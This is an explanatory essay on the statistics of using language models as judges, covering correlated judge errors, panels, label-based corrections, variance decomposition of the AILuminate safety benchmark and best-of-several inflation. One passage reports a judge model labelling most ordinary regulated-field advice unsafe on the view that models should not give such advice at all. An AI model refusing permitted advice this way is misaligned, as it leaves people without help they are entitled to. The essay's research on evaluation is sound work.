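Haiku, Flash-Lite and Luna each chose a winner in 2,351 battles. In 15.8% of these, all three went against the user's vote, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements with users had been independent. Shared bias could explain the gap, but so could users with unusual preferences, since each battle has only one user's vote.

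Suppose that in every battle 70% of users would prefer one answer, and all three judges always choose it. The judges are then always right about what most users prefer, but all three will disagree with the vote in 30% of battles, compared with 2.7% (0.3³) if they disagreed independently. Han and Kim acknowledge that they can't separate shared errors from this noise in users' votes. When the battles between each pair of models are combined, about 120 votes average out individual tastes, and the three judges shared only one wrong conclusion out of 23.

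The same caveat applies to a result that Han and Kim cite from the team that runs Chatbot Arena. Even when twelve judges unanimously preferred one answer, the user had voted for it only 60.6% of the time. Some of the other 39.4% must be votes that most other users would have disagreed with.

### Replacing the judge with a better one

Companies retire models, so anyone who runs a benchmark for long will have to replace the judge. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) compared four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax M2 on four sets of human-labeled answers. After correcting for the number of tests, they found a clear improvement in only two of 18 comparisons between neighboring sizes or releases, both from Qwen3 1.7B to 4B. On LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs in which the worse answer often looks more attractive, that step raised accuracy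 from 46% to 62%.

None of the MiniMax upgrades produced a clear gain, though small gains could have gone undetected. Yang and colleagues' test counts only the items on which exactly one of the two judges is right. If a new judge fixes 30 of the old one's errors on LLMBar and makes 22 new ones, it gets 8 more items right, a gain of 1.9 percentage points. Chance alone would produce a difference of about 7 items in either direction (the square root of 52), so the test can't confirm the improvement. The two judges would still disagree on 52 items, which matters to someone comparing scores from before and after the switch.

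No judge was best on all four datasets, and better judges still had biases. Swapping the order of the answers changed 32% of the smallest Qwen3 model's verdicts and 12% to 15% of the MiniMax models'. Adding harmless padding to an answer changed 55% of the smallest Qwen3 model's verdicts and about 13% of MiniMax's. Norman and colleagues also found almost no correlation between answer length and verdict for any of their 21 judges, which is hard to reconcile with the padding result unless padding changed verdicts in both directions.

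When a judge has to be replaced, the evaluator can have the old and new judges score the same stored answers to measure how much the scores change. Human labels on the answers where the two judges disagree then show which judge is right more often.

### Why panels of judges disappoint

A panel's majority vote can correct individual judges' mistakes when the judges make different ones. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and err independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time. But if all three fail on the same 20% of items, the majority is right only 80% of the time, and adding more judges that fail on those items doesn't improve its accuracy.

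Real judges are closer to the second case. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families how two statements relate, for example whether one follows from the other. Each item had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct. On the first dataset, a panel of independent judges of this quality would have been about 94% accurate. The actual panel was 72.0% accurate, and its best member alone was 71.8% accurate.

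Kohli expresses the overlap as an effective number of votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

Here $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the result is 2.2. Even an unlimited number of judges with this correlation would count for only 1/0.39, or about 2.6. On the 319 items where all nine judges chose the same label, they were right 90.9% of the time.

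Taking a majority vote over one model's repeated verdicts helps even less, because it removes only the model's random errors. Yang and colleagues found that errors in repeated verdicts from Qwen3 judges had a correlation of at least 0.94. Going from one vote to five raised the smallest model's accuracy on LLMBar from 46.3% to 48.2%. Panels that mixed different models also did worse than they would have if their errors had been independent.

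Yang and colleagues also had pairs of judges debate. Accuracy rose by up to 32 points when a weak judge debated a strong one. One such pair reached 89.7%, but its stronger member, GLM-5.1, scored 90.0% alone. The debate software recorded an unreadable first verdict as a vote for answer A, so some of the apparent gain may come from fixing unreadable output.

There is still a good case for panels when nobody knows which judge is best, because a panel reduces the risk of relying on a poor one. Kohli's best judge was Qwen3 32B on the first dataset and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the second, and Kohli needed human labels to find that out. On the first dataset, the judges were right 67.5% of the time on average, and the panel did 4.5 points better. Kohli also cites earlier work by Verga and colleagues, in which a panel of small, varied models outperformed a single large judge. In Han and Kim's data, the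 majority vote of five judges had a tau of 0.78, while the individual judges averaged 0.66.

A panel can also cancel out opposing biases. Han and Kim scored a win as 1 and a loss as 0, and measured how much more each judge favored a provider's models than the voters did.

| Provider of the models being judged | Range across the five judges | Average of the five |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | −0.11 to +0.25 | +0.04 |
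| Google | −0.11 to +0.16 | +0.07 |
| OpenAI | −0.07 to +0.13 | +0.03 |
| Mistral | −0.16 to −0.07 | −0.12 |
| Alibaba | −0.19 to −0.03 | −0.12 |

Averaging across judges removes most of the bias for or against Anthropic's models, because Haiku and Opus lean in opposite directions. It can't remove the bias against Mistral's and Alibaba's models, because all five judges rated them lower than the voters did. A judge from another provider may still be biased. OpenAI's Luna favored Anthropic's models more strongly than Anthropic's own judges did.

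### Correcting a failure rate with human labels

Human labels can do more than help choose a judge. They can also correct its score. Suppose a judge flags 12% of a model's answers as harmful. Its sensitivity, the share of truly harmful answers that it flags, is 0.90. Its specificity, the share of harmless answers that it passes, is 0.95. If the true harmful rate is $\theta$, the observed rate should be

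$$p = \theta \cdot \text{sensitivity} + (1-\theta)(1-\text{specificity})$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

The corrected share of harmful answers is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1), or about 8.2%. Out of 1,000 answers, about 82 are harmful, and the judge flags 74 of them. It also flags 46 of the 918 harmless ones, for a total of 120, which matches the 12% in the formula. More than a third of the flags are false alarms, even though the judge is wrong about only one harmless answer in 20.

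The formula dates from 1978, when Rogan and Gladen used it to correct disease rates from imperfect medical tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to LLM judges and add a confidence interval. The interval has to be wider than the usual one because sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates from a limited number of human labels. Apart from a small-sample adjustment, the variance is

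$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of answers the judge assessed, $q_1$ and $q_0$ are the sensitivity and specificity, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the numbers of harmful and harmless answers that people labeled to estimate them. With 1,000 judged answers and 100 human labels of each kind, the 95% interval runs from about 3% to 13%. Most of this uncertainty comes from estimating the specificity, because nearly all the answers are harmless and a small error in the false-alarm rate affects all of them. Lee and colleagues therefore suggest labeling about ten answers of each kind first and using the results to decide how to divide the remaining labels.

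If 8% of answers are harmful, people would have to read about 1,200 random answers to find 100 harmful ones. If they can read only 200, they might do better to pick them at random and ignore the judge.

Prediction-powered inference combines human labels with the judge's labels. Suppose people find 16 harmful answers among 200 random ones, and the judge flags 24 of the same 200. The judge's rate is 4 percentage points too high on this sample, so the evaluator subtracts 4 points from the judge's rate on all the other answers. A refined version, PPI++, mixes this result with the human-only estimate in the proportion that minimizes the error.

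| Method in this example | Human labels | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw rate | none | ±2.0 points, around the wrong value |
| Correction by sensitivity and specificity | 100 harmful, 100 harmless | ±5.2 points |
| People only | 200 random | ±3.8 points |
| People and judge combined (PPI++) | the same 200, plus 1,000 verdicts on other answers | ±2.9 points |

The raw rate has the smallest margin and is the only misleading one, because its margin doesn't include the judge's systematic error.

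### How many labels a judge can save

In this example, adding the judge to 200 human labels is worth about 150 more labels, and unlimited verdicts from it would be worth only about 210. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that if a judge is no more accurate at judging than the tested model is at its task, no unbiased method can save more than half of the human labels, however many verdicts the judge provides. In their tests with GPT-4 as the judge on MT-Bench, the savings never reached half.

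The limit on how many human labels a judge can save matters most for the newest models, which may be better than any available judge. It doesn't apply when checking an answer is much easier than producing one, or when a strong judge assesses a weak model. Dorner and colleagues found savings of more than half when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

Dorner and colleagues also show how an accurate judge can reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge answers 80 out of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and marks other models by its own answers. Model P gets those 80 right and 5 more, while model Q gets the 80 right and 15 more. On the 20 questions the judge gets wrong, it marks every correct answer as wrong and every wrong answer as correct. P therefore scores 95 and Q scores 85, although their true scores are 85 and 95. This case is extreme, but they also found a ranking badly out of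 order when Llama 3 70B, with 79% accuracy, marked ten leading models on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test.

### When the correction makes things worse

The formula assumes that the judge's sensitivity and specificity on the labeled sample also hold for the answers being scored. If they do, the labeled sample can contain a different proportion of harmful answers than the scored answers do without biasing the result, an advantage over prediction-powered inference. Evaluators may therefore be tempted to measure a judge's error rates on one model's answers and reuse them for other models.

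That correction fails when the judge is less accurate on one model's answers than on another's. Suppose models X and Y both give harmful answers 8.2% of the time, but Y's harmless answers go into more alarming detail, so the judge passes 90% of them, compared with 95% of X's. It will flag 16.6% of Y's answers. Correcting this figure with X's error rates gives 13.6%. Although the true gap between the models is zero, the correction has increased Y's apparent excess of harmful answers over X from 4.6 points to 5.4.

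A mismatch causes a larger error when the judge is worse, because the formula divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus one. This divisor is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. It was 0.85 in the example. If it were 0.10, the formula would multiply any mismatch by ten.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a case with biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Gemma 3 12B's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's. The judge, Mistral Large, assessed both models poorly, with a value of 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's.

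| Estimate of Gemma's lead | Points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Corrected with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Corrected with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ with separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The raw scores put the wrong model ahead, and the shared correction put it ahead by even more. Using separate error rates for each model made the interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ picked the right model but greatly overstated its lead. On math questions, the judge was better and its error rates didn't differ clearly between the models, but the shared correction still gave a confident estimate of −8.9 points when the true difference was 0.3. PPI++ gave −0.9, with an interval that included the true value.

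*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes letting error rates differ between kinds of answers, which would help if the kinds the judge tends to get wrong are known in advance. Correcting for a known bias without human labels is riskier. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) removed the effect of answer length from a judge's preferences, and the share of the two best answers out of seven that the judge found fell from 58% to 52%, because longer answers did rank higher in that dataset.

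Fiedler recommends that anyone who reports a corrected score also report the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model, with intervals, and the number of human labels used to estimate them. If the error rates differ clearly between models, or the judge is barely better than guessing, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of trying other formulas until one gives a convenient answer.

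## Dividing up the error in a safety benchmark

Most of the experiments so far changed one thing at a time, such as the judge or its instructions. To decide whether to pay for more prompts, more judges or more repeats, an evaluator has to compare their effects on the same answers. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) made this comparison for AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the MLCommons consortium, with which Messing is affiliated.

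Messing chose 36 prompts, three from each of 12 kinds of hazard such as hate speech and self-harm, and collected one answer to each from four models: GPT-5.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek Chat v3.1. Dropping three refusals left 141 items, each a prompt and its answer. Three judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) each labeled every item safe or unsafe eight times under each combination of five instruction wordings and three temperatures. This produced 360 verdicts per item and 50,760 in total, for about 12 dollars. About 94% of the verdicts were "safe".

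### How generalizability theory works

Messing's method comes from generalizability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972. It suits exams in which a student's mark depends on the questions and the examiner as well as the student. Stanford AIMS Lab describes a test as a sample from a "universe" of items, judges and occasions that the evaluator might equally well have used. Evaluators can use the theory to estimate how far a score from the sample is likely to be from the average over that universe.

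The first step is to cross the factors by having every judge assess every item several times. Suppose judge A always passes answers 1 and 2 and fails answer 3, while judge B always passes 2 and 3 and fails 1. The judges are equally strict, since each passes two answers out of three, but they disagree about answers 1 and 3. A crossed experiment can separate this kind of disagreement from a difference in strictness.

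| Component of variance | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Item | Some answers get more "safe" verdicts than others, whoever judges them |
| Judge | One judge is stricter than another on all answers |
| Item by judge | Judges disagree about particular answers |
| Residual | The same judge changes its verdict on the same answer |

The second step is to predict the error of designs that nobody has run. In a simplified version with $N$ items, $M$ judges and $R$ repeats, the variance of the average score is

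$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{s}) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}}{M} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item×judge}}}{NM} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{residual}}}{NMR}$$

This formula, like Miller's two-level formula for prompts and answers, divides each component by the number of independent draws of it, so adding items doesn't shrink the judge term. An evaluator who also varies the wording of the instructions can add terms for that variation.

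### How more prompts can make the interval more misleading

In an invented example, the item variance is 0.04, the judge variance is 0.0004, the residual variance is 0.01, and there is no item-by-judge disagreement. A judge variance of 0.0004 means a typical judge's pass rate is about 2 percentage points from the average of all acceptable judges. The evaluator uses one judge and one repeat.

The variance of the verdicts within the run is 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05, so the usual standard error is √(0.05/n), where n is the number of items. The judge's strictness doesn't add to this error because it affects every item equally.

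| Items | True standard error | Usual standard error | How often the usual 95% interval contains the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.030 | 0.022 | 86% |
| 1,000 | 0.021 | 0.007 | 49% |
| 10,000 | 0.020 | 0.002 | 17% |

The "true value" is the average over all acceptable judges, and the last column assumes that errors follow a bell curve. Going from 100 items to 10,000 makes the score only a third more accurate but the usual interval ten times narrower, so adding prompts makes the error bar much more misleading.

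Messing found the same pattern in a simulation that varied the judge, the wording and the temperature. The usual 95% interval contained the true value 45% of the time with 20 items and 5% of the time with 2,000. Messing adjusted the variances to make the pattern easy to see, so these percentages don't apply to any real benchmark.

### What varied in AILuminate

| Component | Share of the variance in single verdicts |
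|---|---|
| Item by judge | 44.2% |
| Residual | 28.5% |
| Item, within a hazard category | 17.9% |
| Hazard category | 4.2% |
| Item by wording | 4.0% |
| Everything else | 1.2% |

Disagreement between judges about particular answers is by far the largest component of the error. The wording of the instructions and the temperature each account for less than 5%. Messing concludes that improving the instructions would do little for precision, but a language model wrote the five wordings as paraphrases, so they probably resemble each other more than five people's instructions would. Across Zhang's twelve versions of a judge's instructions, one model's measured rate of harmful answers varied by 24 points.

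Messing then used the components to predict the error of 360 designs. Compared with one judge, one wording and no repeats, using three judges and three wordings cuts the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Using three judges, all five wordings and eight repeats costs 120 times as much as the basic design and cuts the error by only a further 3%. With three judges, doubling the number of items reduces the error variance by 39%, while adding five repeats reduces it by less than 0.1%.

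The table explains only part of the 49% reduction in standard error. Using three judges and three wordings divides the item-by-judge and item-by-wording components by three and the residual by nine, but leaves the item and category components unchanged. The total falls from about 99 to 41, which lowers the standard error by only about 35%. The rest of the reduction must come from components that don't shrink as items are added, which the table includes in "everything else". The main one is probably an interaction between wording and judge, which arises when a wording makes one judge stricter but not another.

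This interaction would have to make up only about 0.7% of the variance in single verdicts to bring the reduction to 49%. Averaging over 141 items reduces the contribution of the other 99% to about 0.7% as well. So a component too small to have its own row in the table seems to cause about half of the error in the basic design's average score. With ten times as many items, it would cause about nine tenths. A component's share of the variance in single verdicts is therefore a poor guide to its share of the error in an average.

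Messing also checked the usual error bars on the 45 single configurations made by combining the three judges, five wordings and three temperatures. On average, the usual standard error was 43% smaller than the one from the full formula. The usual 95% interval contained the average of all configurations in 80% of cases, compared with 93% for the corrected interval. The 80% is probably too high, because all 45 configurations judged the same answers, so an unlucky choice of items couldn't move any of them away from that average. With new items each time, a standard error that is 43% too small would give intervals that contain the true value about 74% of the time.

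### Prompts, judges or repeats

The invented example shows how differently the same 300 verdicts can perform.

| Design | Standard error |
|---|---|
| One judge, 100 items, three repeats | 0.029 |
| One judge, 300 items | 0.024 |
| Three judges, all on the same 100 items | 0.024 |
| Three judges, each on a different 100 of 300 items | 0.017 |

Repeats help least because they reduce only the residual. Adding items and adding judges help equally here because the item and judge terms happen to be equal at 100 items. At 10,000 items, adding two judges would reduce the standard error from 0.020 to 0.012, while tripling the number of items would leave it at 0.020.

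The last design in the table is the best because it gets both benefits without extra verdicts. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) proved in *CyclicJudge* that this kind of rotation has the lowest variance of the strategies they compared. They tested it on MT-Bench with five models that also served as judges. With five verdicts per question, a single judge ranked a different model first than the full panel did in 51% of trials. Having all five judges score one answer reduced this to 27%, and giving each judge a separate answer to score reduced it to 20%. The last option requires five answers per question, which matters if answers are expensive. Since the panel's average is the reference, rotation can't correct a bias that all five judges share.

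Kishore's (2026) tutorial for language researchers, *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, covers a larger set of designs. It uses simulated scores for 120 emails in which learners of English ask a professor for more time. Reliability here means how well the scores would rank the emails if the evaluator switched to other acceptable prompt wordings and judges.

| Wordings | Judges | Repeats | Verdicts per email | Reliability |
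|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 12 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 60 | 0.94 |

A researcher who only repeated one configuration would have found agreement of about 0.93 between runs and might have reported that as the reliability, when the correct figure for a single verdict is 0.74. The order of the rows depends on the variances Kishore put into the simulation, but repeats also came last in Messing's real data.

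When the aim is to compare models, a judge's overall strictness cancels out as long as the same judge assesses all of them. What remains is the judge's tendency to favor some models over others. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, shows that this puts a ceiling on the reliability of a comparison with a single judge:

$$\text{ceiling} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{model}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{model}} + \sigma^2_{\text{model×judge}}}$$

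The number of items doesn't appear in this formula, so adding items only brings the reliability closer to the ceiling. With MT-Bench's own instructions, Anand estimates the ceiling at 0.798 for one judge. To reach a reliability of 0.75, an evaluator needs 77 items with one judge or 30 items with two. An evaluator with only one judge can't reach 0.80 with any number of items.

The ceiling almost disappears when judges compare two answers instead of scoring one. Anand estimates it at 0.986 for comparisons with a fixed baseline, though the interval is wide (0.934 to 1.000) because only 11 systems were involved. Judges seem to agree much more on which of two answers is better than on how favorably to score each model. Anand's pairwise judges had a position bias of 8.6 percentage points, so each comparison should still be run in both orders.

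An evaluator can find out which component of the error is largest before paying for a full run. For about 16 dollars, Messing had three judges rate the political leaning of 30 answers under three wordings, and this pilot ranked the main components in the same order as the full run, which cost 75 dollars. The pilot's estimate of the error variance was 26% too low for ratings from 1 to 5 and within 6% of the full run's figure for pairwise comparisons. The pilot is therefore better for choosing a design than for calculating the final error bars.

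Any such pilot has to check that each repeat gets a new response from the judge. When Anand first ran the experiment, the service that passed requests to the judges returned a stored response for 99.8% of the repeats. The residual variance came out as zero, which would have made the judges look perfectly consistent.

### Reporting the best of several configurations

A developer who tries several judge configurations and publishes the highest score will overstate the model's quality, even if every one of the scores is genuine. If the scores vary between configurations with a standard deviation of $\sigma_{\text{config}}$ and follow a bell curve, the expected inflation from trying $K$ of them is

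$$\text{inflation} = \sigma_{\text{config}} \cdot \mathbb{E}[\max(Z_1, \dots, Z_K)]$$

where each $Z$ is an independent draw from a standard bell curve. The expected maximum is 0.85 for three draws and 1.54 for ten. In the invented example, judges differ with a standard deviation of 2 points, so picking the most favorable of ten would add about 3 points.

If the developer chose a lenient judge, that judge will also be lenient on new prompts, so the inflated score will seem to replicate when the model is tested again. Retesting would remove only the part of the inflation that comes from lucky verdicts.

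For AILuminate, Messing estimates that choosing the best of ten configurations would add 0.06 to the safe rate. That is probably too high, because the average safe rate was already 0.94 and can't exceed 1. For ratings of political leaning on a five-point scale, the estimated gain is 0.26 points. Averaging over three judges would cut that gain by 30%, and averaging over five wordings as well would cut it by 46%. With one judge, averaging over eight wordings would cut it by only 12%, because most of the variation comes from the judges.

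This kind of selection is possible when developers run a benchmark themselves. On a leaderboard whose operator chooses the judge, they can't pick a lenient one, but they can submit many versions of a model. Messing cites Singh and colleagues, who found that Meta had tested 27 private versions of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena before its launch and published only the best score. Messing puts the expected maximum for 27 draws at about 1.95 and says that this means roughly 40% more inflation than ten draws would produce, but 1.95 is only about 27% more than the 1.54 expected for ten. The Llama 4 case is also only partly comparable, because different versions of a model differ in quality, so some of the winner's lead may have been real.

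### Is the judge a random draw?

The calculation for 10,000 prompts treats the judge as one of several that the evaluator could equally well have chosen. But a benchmark's judge is arguably part of its definition. If a score means "the share of answers that GPT-4o labels safe under these instructions", GPT-4o's strictness isn't an error, and the judge term drops out of the formula. The usual standard error of 0.002 is then correct.

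Messing accepts part of this objection. Messing treats the judge and the temperature as fixed choices, arguing that there is no meaningful population to draw them from. The full formula therefore includes terms for how judges interact with items and wordings but none for a judge's overall strictness, and Messing recommends reporting the judge's effect separately. But the test of the 45 configurations counts an interval as wrong if it does not contain the average of all three judges. That standard is reasonable only if one wants the result to hold beyond the judge that produced it.

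The choice can change the results a lot. In Kishore's example, the reliability of the design with four wordings and three judges rises from 0.93 to 0.98 if the judges count as fixed. Kishore considers the higher figure legitimate for the narrower claim about what these three judges think. Zhu and colleagues take a middle position, in which the evaluator wants to know the average verdict of a particular panel. They multiply the judge term by

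$$\frac{K_{\text{tot}} - K}{K_{\text{tot}} - 1}$$

where $K$ is the number of judges used and $K_{\text{tot}}$ is the size of the panel. The term is zero when the whole panel judges, since no judge is then left out.

Evaluators can't use statistics to decide which claim they should make. A developer who tracks one model over time with one judge can treat the judge as fixed. But someone who reads that a model is "94% safe" will usually take this as a statement about the model, even if the small print names the judge, so differences between acceptable judges count as error.

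Treating judges as random requires deciding which ones are acceptable, and that choice can affect the results. Anand's first estimate of the ceiling for MT-Bench, using generic instructions, was 0.60 for a group of nine judges that included a deliberately weak one and an outdated one. With only the six current judges, it was 0.80.

Averaging over judges also makes little sense when they apply different standards. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had six judges assess 300 answers from GPT-4o mini, mostly advice in regulated fields such as finance and automated decisions about people. Unlike the other judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the answers unsafe, explaining that a language model shouldn't give such advice at all. Pairs of judges agreed 74% of the time on average, but Krippendorff's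 alpha was −0.04, which is no better than chance. If five judges always said "safe" and the sixth said "unsafe" about three quarters of the time, average agreement would be 75%, so one judge could account for nearly all the disagreement.

The average unsafe rate of such a panel describes neither standard. An evaluator would learn more by deciding whether a model should give financial advice and writing that decision into the judge's instructions. Messing found a similar problem when three judges compared pairs of political answers. Depending on the configuration, Haiku chose answer A in 5% to 15% of cases, GPT-4o in 22% to 34% and Gemini in 55% to 71%. The average was 34%. Messing left this case out of the test of error bars because no interval could make that average meaningful.

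### How far the 44% carries over

The 44% share for item-by-judge disagreement depends heavily on which answers the judges saw. According to Messing, the judges were unanimous on most items, and the disagreement came from the 6% that were borderline (eight or nine answers). When the same three judges assessed a smaller set of 24 items, the share was only 24%.

On those 24 items, Messing also tested three stronger judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), whose share was 61%, and three open models, whose share was 28%. Messing takes this as proof that the disagreement is genuine, not a result of mixing strong and weak judges. The result does suggest that better judges won't necessarily agree more. But if 6% of the 24 items were also borderline, that would be only one or two, and a single one could change these percentages a lot.

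The item-by-judge share also depends on the scale. Messing's main analysis treats a change from 98% to 99% as equal to a change from 50% to 51%. A common alternative for yes-or-no data uses the logarithm of the odds, which gives more weight to changes near 0% or 100%. On that scale, the share for the same verdicts is 87%. Item-by-judge disagreement is the largest component on both scales, but neither percentage would apply to a benchmark on which models fail half the time.

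In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, a different Zhu (2026) explains why shares of variance generalize poorly. Zhu built 210 short science answers from known parts, so that the correct verdict on every point of a checklist was certain. On the 180 answers with readable verdicts, the judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, was wrong about 4.7% of the points. KR-20, a standard reliability coefficient, was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones. A reader who saw only the first figure might have called the judge unreliable, though a perfect judge would have scored almost the same.

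KR-20 measures how consistently the points of a checklist rank the answers, which depends mostly on how much the answers differ in quality. In Zhu's simulation, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 for the same judge error rate, depending on the spread in answer quality. Zhu therefore criticizes Choi and colleagues for treating a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model can't serve as a judge. A study with one judge and one set of instructions can't measure how much the judge contributes, because nothing about the judge varies. Zhu recommends comparing the verdicts with correct labels or varying the instructions. Messing varied both the judge and the instructions, so this part of the critique doesn't apply, but the percentages still depend on the items.

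Three judges are also too few to estimate well how much judges in general differ. In Kishore's simulation, the estimated variance in strictness among three judges was 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136, a roughly 200-fold range. Zhu found that three wordings are just as inadequate, since estimates from single studies varied by about as much as the quantity being estimated. Having the same few judges score thousands of items doesn't help, because the estimate's precision depends on the number of judges.

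The mix of hazards in a benchmark also affects the error. On requests about violence, crime and similar harms, Vishnubhotla and colleagues' six judges agreed 92% of the time about whether an answer was safe, with an alpha of 0.60. They agreed far less on regulated advice. In Messing's data, however, repeated verdicts varied least on specialized advice. The two studies used different answers and mostly different judges, but together they suggest that judges can each be consistent about advice and still disagree with each other, which an evaluator who only repeated one judge would not detect.

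Each model in Messing's study answered each prompt only once, so the item component mixes lasting differences between answers with chance variation in a single answer. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues collected ten answers per question on MT-Bench and found that the variance between answers to the same question was 0.27 for the small Qwen 2.5 7B and too small to detect for Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Collecting only one answer per question may therefore add little error for strong models, at least on ordinary questions. Answers to borderline safety requests could vary more, since models sometimes refuse them and sometimes don't.

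The 141 items also pool the answers of four models to the same 36 prompts. Messing's overall safe rate of 94.2%, plus or minus 2.8 points, therefore doesn't describe any particular model, and Anand objects that this kind of analysis does little to show how well a benchmark distinguishes between models. The margin is probably too narrow even for the pooled rate. The formula treats the 141 items as independent, but a prompt that draws an unsafe answer from one model is more likely to draw one from the others, so the effective number of independent items is somewhere between 36 and 141.
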